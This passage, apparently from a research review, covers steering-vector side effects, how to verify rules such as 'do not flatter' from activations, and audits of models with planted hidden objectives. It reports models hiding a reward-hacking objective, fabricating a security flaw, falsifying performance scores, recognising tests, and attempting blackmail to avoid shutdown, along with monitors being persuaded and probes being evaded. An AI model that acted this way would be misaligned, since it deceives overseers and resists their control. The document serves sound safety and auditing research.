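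A vector that changes the intended behaviour may change others as well. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured these side effects for five steering methods:

| Method | Direction | Change to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Projects the direction out at every layer |
| ACE | Difference in means | Resets the projection at one layer to its average on negative examples |
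| CAA | Difference in means, from two-option questions | Adds the direction at one layer, after the user's prompt |
| PCA | Main direction of variation in the activations | Adds the direction at one layer |
| LAT | Main direction of variation in differences between random pairs | Adds directions at several layers |

In the earlier flattery example, ACE would reset the projection to the frank average of 1.4, whereas DIM would reduce it to zero.

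They applied the methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with five separate aims: removing refusal, reducing explicit bias, reducing implicit bias, reducing hallucinations that contradict or go beyond a supplied text, and reducing factual errors when no text is supplied. After each intervention they tested the model on 18 datasets, which covered these behaviours as well as reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep talking.

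They call unintended change "entanglement" and measure it by

E = √((1/|P|) Σ_{d in P} (y′_d − y_d)²)

P is the set of datasets outside the steered area, and y_d and y′_d are the scores on dataset d before and after steering. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If one of four datasets changes by 40 percentage points and the rest stay the same, E is 20 points. If all four change by 10 points, the total change is the same but E is 10 points. Improvements raise E as much as harm does, so a high E is a reason to check the individual results.

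Side effects lowered scores for social behaviours by up to 76 percentage points. Removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26 points. Depending on the model, steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 25 points to the right or up to 28 points to the left. Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2%.

The political result needs some caution. Llama chose neither option in 67% of its answers in the standard tests, and Gemma in 35%, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two option letters instead. The opinions the models express in conversation might shift less, or differently. The social-behaviour tests had about 110 prompts each, limited responses to 64 tokens and used GPT-4o as a judge, but a fall of 76 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

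These effects occurred even though the standard tests excluded vectors that changed predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence above 0.1. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled when the researchers steered refusal or hallucination. Steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those for the target behaviour usually reduced side effects, but it worked poorly for bias because those prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

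Side effects also depended on the method used to compute the vector. PCA and CAA vectors both helped Llama get more facts right, but PCA also reduced hallucination about supplied texts, while CAA increased it. Developers can therefore choose between vectors with similar effects on the target behaviour by testing other behaviours, even if neither vector is the direction the model itself uses.

### Steering within a capability budget

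Raj put an explicit limit on one kind of side effect, the loss of general ability. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer that gave the largest behavioural change, then tested nine strengths from −2 to 2 on three benchmarks covering academic knowledge, school science and common sense. A strength α was acceptable if

min over k of L_k(α) ≥ −ε

L_k is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k, and ε is the allowed loss, set at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If accuracy fell by 1 point with an interval from −2.5 to 0.5, the setting would pass with an allowed loss of 3 points but fail with an allowed loss of 1. Raj selected the acceptable strength with the largest effect and tested it unchanged on new questions.

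With a budget of 1 point, not steering was the best acceptable choice in 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and sign. Only 9 of the other 24 both changed the behaviour and stayed within the budget on new questions. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 did both, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. The poor result for the smallest budget may partly reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage.

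The behavioural effects were almost the same size on new questions as on the questions used for selection, averaging 12.4 and 12.5 percentage points respectively, but they were weaker on new topics. Sycophancy directions learned from political questions and tested on questions about language research, or the reverse, kept a median of 46.5% of their effect in cases where they had clearly worked on the original topic.

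A budget protects only the abilities it covers. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the budget. Raj used only 64 of the problems, so the fall was clear in just 14 of 56 individual cases. Perplexity on encyclopedia text also rose by 6.6%. Siu and colleagues' finding that steering does not harm reasoning may therefore not extend to multi-step problems, since they mostly used multiple-choice questions and did not let the model reason before answering.

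### Whether cosine predicts effects between behaviours

Raj also tested whether steering one behaviour mainly affects the behaviours whose directions are close to it, as people might assume from a map of directions. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Raj steered each one and measured the other six, at seven depths in all four models, for 1,176 measurements. Each steering vector was 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer.

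The rank correlation between the cosine and the effect was 0.29. It was positive in all four models and is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only magnitudes, the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The cosine therefore weakly predicts whether steering one behaviour will raise or lower another, and barely predicts by how much.

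A small linear example shows that the cosine between two steering vectors does not determine whether steering one behaviour affects the other. Let v_A = (1, 0) be the steering vector for behaviour A and v_B = (0, 1) the one for B. Suppose the later layers produce A with strength equal to the first coordinate, and B with strength equal to the second coordinate plus half the first. Adding v_A then raises B by 0.5, although the cosine between the vectors is zero, while adding v_B leaves A unchanged. Suppose a third behaviour, C, has the steering vector (0.8, 0.6), but the later layers produce it from the second coordinate alone. Its vector has a cosine of 0.8 with v_A, but adding v_A has no effect on C.

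The effect of v_A on another behaviour depends on how v_A lines up with whatever the later layers use to produce that behaviour, and the other behaviour's steering vector can be a poor guide to this. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't represent the one-way effect of A on B. The average effect on other behaviours also varied with depth, from about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the model to 0.6–1.6 points at the other depths.

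This seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' results, in which the cosine predicted the effect on sycophancy very well. But their vectors there came from the same model and layer, many from the same examples, and their cosines ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A high cosine between two versions of a sycophancy direction is a good reason to expect similar effects, but a modest cosine between sycophancy and refusal is a poor basis for predicting how changing one will affect the other. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that a cosine near zero did not guarantee that two traits would combine.

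Distances on a map are best read as similarities between vectors, which help a developer spot near-duplicates and decide what to test. Even if sycophancy and hallucination lie far apart, a developer can't assume that reducing one will leave the other unchanged. A map meant to guide steering therefore needs a separate table of measured effects, with one entry for each ordered pair of behaviours and a note of the layer and strength used. At a single layer and strength, that means 42 entries for Raj's seven behaviours and 2,756 for the 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues mapped. With a table as large as the second, a developer would probably have to measure only the pairs where a side effect would do the most harm.

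## Checking internal structure against intended behaviour

To show whether a model behaves as its developers intended, a verifier has to connect a written rule, such as "do not flatter users", to something in the activations, and the connection has to hold wherever people use the model. It is not enough that a direction passes every statistical check and changes the model's answers when researchers steer along it.

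### The argument a verifier needs

A full argument that a model follows a rule has five premises:

- The developers have described the intended behaviour clearly enough to tell following the rule from breaking it.
- Models that follow the rule differ internally from models that break it, in a way researchers can test.
- The map covers the structure that matters for this behaviour.
- The labels on the map keep their meaning in deployment, when people use the model.
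- The model has no route to the forbidden behaviour that the map leaves out.

If the five premises were independent and each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If any premise were false, the map couldn't establish that the model behaves well, but that wouldn't mean the model misbehaves.

Even describing the intended behaviour can be hard, as the rule against flattery shows. Praising a good essay isn't flattery, but giving a bad essay the same praise probably is, although kindness may be a reason to praise a beginner more generously. A user who asks for a glowing wedding toast wants exaggeration. A verifier doesn't need a definition that settles every case. They can collect cases on which people agree and limit the conclusion to those, as behavioural tests also have to do.

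The rule's implications for activations are harder to state. A verifier can't require the flattery direction to stay inactive, because a model may represent flattery in order to avoid it, just as a moderation model represents toxicity that it never writes. Two models could also follow the rule equally well with quite different internal structures.

The best reply is to test what the praise depends on. Suppose a model represents the quality of an essay as q and the user's hope for approval as u, and that the strength of its praise is

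P = q + βu

Suppose a model's praise for an essay equals q + βu, where q is the essay's quality and u is how hopeful the user is. If the model doesn't flatter, β is zero, wherever the model stores q and u. If β is 0.5 and the essay has a quality of 4, an indifferent user (u = 0) gets praise of 4 and a hopeful user (u = 4) gets praise of 6. A researcher could copy the representation of u from one conversation into the other, leave q unchanged and see whether the praise changes.

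Rewriting the user's message would also reveal the extra praise, but not its cause. The user's hope might raise the model's estimate of the essay from 4 to 6, and the model would then report that estimate accurately, with β at zero. A model that estimated 4 and knowingly reported 6 would give the same answer. A developer would probably want to train the two models differently, so looking inside them helps here. This requires a way to change u without changing q, and steering vectors often have side effects.

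### Coverage, deployment and unmapped routes

Nobody has a good measure of how much of the relevant structure a map covers. Natural language autoencoders, for example, preserve most of the variance in activations, but the missing part could include what produces a behaviour such as flattery. A verifier can argue that the map needs to cover only what affects the behaviour being checked. Researchers can estimate this coverage by training a known fault into a model and counting how often auditors find it. The detection rate is useful, but it applies only to faults that resemble the planted one.

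What a direction represents can also change after the map is finished, as it did for the truth direction during conversations about chakras. A developer can recheck labels on samples of real conversations. This works fairly well for flattery, because a person can read the essay that was praised and decide whether the praise was fair. It works less well for a hidden belief or intention, because a conversation may contain no evidence of whether the label is correct.

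Ruling out unmapped routes is the hardest step because it requires a claim about everything the researchers did not find. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

One reply is to block the known routes and measure whether praise still rises with the user's hope for approval. If it does, there must be another route. If it doesn't, the known routes account for the flattery on the prompts tested, though unusual prompts could still activate another route.

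The Deception Team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that a model needs a consistent representation of the truth to keep up a false story across many situations. Different routes to strategic deception would then share something that a probe could detect. The argument is plausible for elaborate lies, but flattery may not need a plan. The team accepts that a model could learn a false denial as a reflex. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, similarly warns that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not appear in the lens.

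### What a low sycophancy reading leaves open

Strong internal evidence that a model does not flatter users would combine several results. The model would still represent good and bad essays differently when the user was desperate for approval, and its praise would follow that difference. Changing the model's representation of the user's hope for approval would not change the praise. A version of the model deliberately trained to flatter should fail the same tests, because if it passed, the tests might be unable to detect flattery.

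A low projection onto a sycophancy direction is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, frank answers had an average projection of 1.4 and flattering ones 6.4, with a midpoint of 3.9. Suppose a 200-token answer has one gushing sentence of 10 tokens, each with a projection of 6.4, and the other 190 tokens are at 1.4. The answer's average is 1.65, so an alarm set at 3.9 would not sound. Using the highest token projection instead of the average would catch that sentence but cause more false alarms.

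A low projection on every token would not establish that the model behaves as intended. The direction might track agreement but not praise, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for the two. The model might have misjudged the essay, in which case its praise would be sincere. It might flatter through a different part of the network, or only in a language for which the threshold is wrong. It might also be behaving better because it has detected that it is being tested.

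FAR.AI suggests an approach that could avoid mapping every route, similar to the follow-up question in Hollinsworth and colleagues' deception probe. To test for flattery, a developer might ask the model whether it praised an essay more than it thought the essay deserved, supply the reply "No", and check whether a lie detector flags that reply. If the model had knowingly exaggerated, the reply would be false whichever route had produced the praise. The test would not catch a sincere misjudgement. FAR.AI considers it an open question whether detectors work reliably on replies the model did not choose itself.

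### Comparing model defaults with a psychologist's ratings

Zeng and colleagues compared the 17 clinician traits in their 53-trait map with a human standard. A board-certified psychologist who had not seen the steering results rated 7 of these traits as desirable and 10 as undesirable. Both models had the same six "natural" traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, and the psychologist rated all six as desirable. The models matched the ratings on every trait except an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation and which neither model showed strongly by default. If six of the 17 traits were picked at random, the chance that all six would be desirable is 7 in 12,376, or about 1 in 1,800.

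The agreement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it concerns the models' outputs more than their internal structure. The "natural" label depends on the judge's score for unsteered answers and on how much steering raises that score. Only steering involves changing activations, and its effect is also measured by scoring answers. Zeng and colleagues could have made nearly the same comparison by scoring the models' unsteered answers, without computing any persona vectors.

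Some of the trait names also make agreement easy. "Premature reassurance", "excessive validation" and "over-pathologizing" describe faults, so a model can avoid them and a psychologist can disapprove of them without agreeing about anything subtle. The researchers describe all ten undesirable traits as steerable, but each model's counts include one intractable clinician trait, a different one in each model, so at least one undesirable trait must have resisted steering in one model. This does not affect the 16 matches, which depend only on whether a trait is natural.

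To compare the structure itself, researchers would need to predict how a good clinician arrives at an answer. For example, they might expect empathetic replies to depend on the model's representation of the patient's distress. They could test this by changing that representation. If the replies stayed the same, the model might be producing sympathetic phrases whenever the conversation looked like therapy.

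### What a constitution changes inside a model

A constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train a model. In *ATLAS*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal effects of this training. ATLAS is the name of their research programme, and their "charts" are local patterns in the activations. These charts do not form an atlas in the mathematical sense.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B using adapters, small sets of extra weights that can be switched on and off. They compared an informative constitution with a random control. For the same text, they subtracted the activations with the adapter off from those with it on. With the informative constitution, the differences formed a recognisable pattern in 310 of 320 reviewed cases, including all 84 in which the behavioural score flipped.

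The pattern also appeared in 226 of the 236 cases where the score did not flip (96%), so its presence barely helps to predict whether the behaviour changed. Activations did move somewhat further within the pattern when the score flipped.

An intervention test found no sign that the model relied on the pattern. Editing the activations within the pattern changed the behavioural measure by −0.057, but so did editing the part at right angles to it. A random edit had no effect. Seneque and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that this compact structure is enough to produce the behaviour.

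The change wasn't always an improvement either. In one example from Seneque and colleagues, the version of Gemma trained on the informative constitution supported a governor's request to delay elections and remove external oversight, while the random control gave a muddled answer that leaned towards refusing. They describe the first answer as a more coherent harmful one. Training on a constitution can evidently change a model's activations clearly without making it behave as a developer would want.

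They then searched for the same pattern in Phi-4 Mini, putting the constitution in its prompt instead of training it. The closest match separated 32 answers given with the informative constitution from 32 given with the control, with an AUROC of 0.984. None of 21 control patterns exceeded 0.669. But the two groups had different prompts, so the pattern may partly reflect the text of the constitution rather than its effect on the answer.

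A second test of the same pattern gave an AUROC of 0.622, with a confidence interval from 0.441 to 0.785, so the result could be no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions the scores were 0.434 and 0.452, slightly below chance. One reviewer judged what Phi's answers meant, and changed 41 of the automatic labels in the main test. This reviewer could see which constitution each answer went with. The behavioural result would be more convincing if it came from independent reviewers who could not see this.

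The study also reports a related pattern in recordings from the frontal cortex of mice, with an average AUROC of 0.72 across five held-out animals. This result is not evidence that a language model follows its constitution.

For a more direct test, researchers could train copies of one model on constitutions that differ in a single rule, such as whether to flatter users. They could then check whether the difference between the copies' activations predicts flattery on new prompts, and whether reversing that difference reverses the behaviour.

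### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can test an auditing method on a model with a planted fault because they already know what the audit should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to hide an objective. The training documents described an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models in the invented study gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

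An AI agent then investigated the model. To succeed, it had to discover that the model was using knowledge of documented biases to exploit them. Finding a single habit, such as favouring chocolate, was not enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data. Without the natural language autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Features from a sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as favouring chocolate, but not the objective that connected them.

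When the agent could search only the pretraining text, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and adding the autoencoder gave no further benefit. The autoencoder is therefore most useful when nobody has access to the training data or when no single document explains the fault.

The result also depended on which layer the researchers read. They chose one just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not have earlier work to guide their choice of layer. The team had also revised the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. This seems fair given the audit's aim, but it may have helped the new tool.

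At these detection rates, a clean audit is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit detects such objectives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

Ten independent clean audits would reduce it to about 2%, but repeated audits with one tool would probably miss the same problems. The calculation is somewhat harsh, because an agent that failed to name the objective might still have noticed behaviour worth investigating.

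In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model with the same kind of hidden objective. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words, even when the user asked only for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a model without the objective, and the older logit lens showed neither in the model that had it. But the researchers knew which words to count, and someone who didn't would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

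They also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were common in its readouts and almost absent from those of a baseline model. The words became more common after reinforcement learning on coding tasks and less common after safety training, as one would expect if they reflected a disposition to cheat.

However, they were already common after the model trained on documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. The readout could therefore partly reflect those documents. It would be a good reason to investigate a model, but not enough to conclude that it cheats.

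### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

For an ordinary model, auditors have no known correct answer to compare an internal reading with, so they have to check it in other ways. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, an early version sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began. In one conversation, descriptions of activations from before the word "vodka" in the user's message already mentioned Russian.

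Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The autoencoder's descriptions helped them decide where to look, and the training data provided independent evidence. Removing those examples and retraining the model would test the explanation most directly.

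In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had instructions to report results accurately. The activation descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence an output, and found that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

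A similar case shows that a single word is easy to misread. In an Opus 4.6 transcript where the model silently corrected a tool's wrong result, the J-lens gave "hiding" and later "secret". Gurnee and colleagues connect "hiding" to the system prompt, which presented tool calls as private. The word could be mistaken for a plan to conceal the error, but it appeared before the tool had returned anything. In the rigged calculator case, references to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret them as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to mislead.

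Other J-lens readings are easier to connect with misconduct. After failing to find a security flaw in some code, Opus 4.6 decided to add a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" on the word "add", before the model's text mentioned any deception. In another test, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it wrote the false figures. A careful reader could have caught both actions from the transcript. The readings mainly add evidence about when the plan changed and whether the model represented the new plan as deceptive.

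### When the model recognises a test

Good behaviour in an audit is less reassuring if it depends on the model recognising the audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per response from Opus 4.6 and counted a response as test-aware if the description of the activation at any of those tokens mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as test-aware. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text. According to Anthropic, the rate was 26% on a set of real programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

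The researchers could not observe what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect its beliefs. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise. Measured awareness rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered away from it. The steering result is less surprising, since adding a vector for "this is a test" should make a description mention tests.

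The percentages depend on how many tokens are sampled, so they do not measure the strength of the model's test awareness. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of a positive description, 22% of responses would count as aware with 50 sampled tokens, but only 5% with 10. The method also missed clear cases in a blackmail test, where it found less awareness than was explicit in the model's own text, probably because the 50 sampled tokens often included none from the relevant sentence. The percentages are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often test awareness occurs.

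Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affects behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 access to emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". With these directions removed, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

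The unmodified model's perfect record was therefore partly due to recognising the test, but not entirely, because the altered model still declined in 93% of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Removing the same number of unrelated directions and comparing the results would help to rule out general disruption as the cause of the change. This is still one of the better examples of an internal test adding to a behavioural one, because the developer had a specific reason to doubt the perfect record and could test whether that doubt was justified.

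### What happens if training rewards a good reading

Once a map can detect flattery, a developer may be tempted to train the model to score better on it. This could reduce flattery, or it could only make the flattery harder to detect. Suppose flattery equals a + c, where the developer's direction detects a but not c. Human raters like flattery, so training rewards it, and the developer subtracts twice the detected part as a penalty. Let kc²/2 be the difficulty of learning the undetected route. Training then maximises

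(a + c) − 2a − kc²/2

If neither a nor c can be negative, the best values are a = 0 and c = 1/k. A model that starts with a = 1 and c = 0 has a flattery level of 1. At the best values, its projection is zero, the ideal reading, however hard the other route is to learn. But flattery stays at 1 if that route is easy to learn (k = 1), and falls to 0.1 if it is hard (k = 10).

FAR.AI expects something like the second case in ordinary reinforcement learning. Its researchers argue that a model's abilities depend on its existing representations, so suppressing those representations tends to do damage, and that learning entirely new ones late in training is difficult. They also argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs. A reinforcement-learning score indicates which answers to make more likely, but not how to change each activation to satisfy a probe. Training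 directly through the probe would provide that information.

FAR.AI reports surprisingly little optimisation against probes in experiments using tasks whose answers a program could check. This is encouraging, but those tasks differ from conversations in which people may reward flattery. A model could also keep its representations intact and learn to phrase flattery in ways the probe misses.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on natural language autoencoders, warns that rewarding harmless-looking descriptions would encourage a model to satisfy the reader of its activations, making audits less useful. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some measurements out of training. These need to differ substantially from the measurements used in training, because scores on a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the penalised one would probably improve along with it.

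Training can also change internal readings even when it doesn't reward those changes. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in its J-lens readouts. Removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement. Without the removal test, the new words might have meant only that the model had learned to talk about honesty.

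### How much to expect from looking inside

FAR.AI begins its case for "white-box" monitoring, which reads a model's activations, with the weaknesses of "black-box" monitoring, which uses only the model's text. Black-box monitoring usually relies on another language model to check the text for problems. The team built a monitor that judged dangerous answers accurately except when reviewing its own help with biological weapons, which it always labelled safe. Another model persuaded a weaker monitor to accept code that just returned a memorised test answer. A third pursued a trivial secret goal, using the word "incidentally" in answers about physics, and convincingly denied it unless the user supplied a password.

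A linear probe has no goals and can't collude with the model or be persuaded by its arguments. It also takes little compute and can use information in the activations that doesn't appear in the model's text. If such detectors worked well, developers could find deception before release, change the training and try again. FAR.AI acknowledges that a probe may pick out the wrong representation and fail on unfamiliar data, where the broad knowledge of a language model used as a monitor could help. It therefore recommends using both kinds of monitor, and considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard.

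Companies already use probes for the narrower purpose of detecting attempts to misuse a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes such systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's work concerned cyberattacks, and known methods of getting around safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every kind of monitor it tried. Neither company's study tested whether a model could learn to evade its probes during reinforcement learning. It is easier to check whether a probe has detected a user's dangerous request than whether it has detected a model's hidden intention, because people can read the request.

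In December 2026, Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that meets present-day safety needs, including monitors that read activations. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had written in an earlier essay that recent breakthroughs gave interpretability a real chance of success. Anthropic tries to confirm findings from natural language autoencoders by independent methods before fully trusting them, and considers the autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

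Lindsey still argues for looking inside models after this change, and says the work has become more urgent because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey also notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs evidence from inside its models to investigate incidents in which they attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator can start with a known event and compare several explanations for it, whereas a monitor has to find the rare bad case among a very large number of ordinary conversations.

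FAR.AI and Anthropic disagree less than their emphasis suggests, since both favour monitors that read activations and neither treats an internal reading as sufficient by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Researchers would get stronger evidence by giving some models faults that the monitor's designers had never seen, mixing these models with ordinary ones, and publishing how often the monitor missed a fault or flagged a harmless model.
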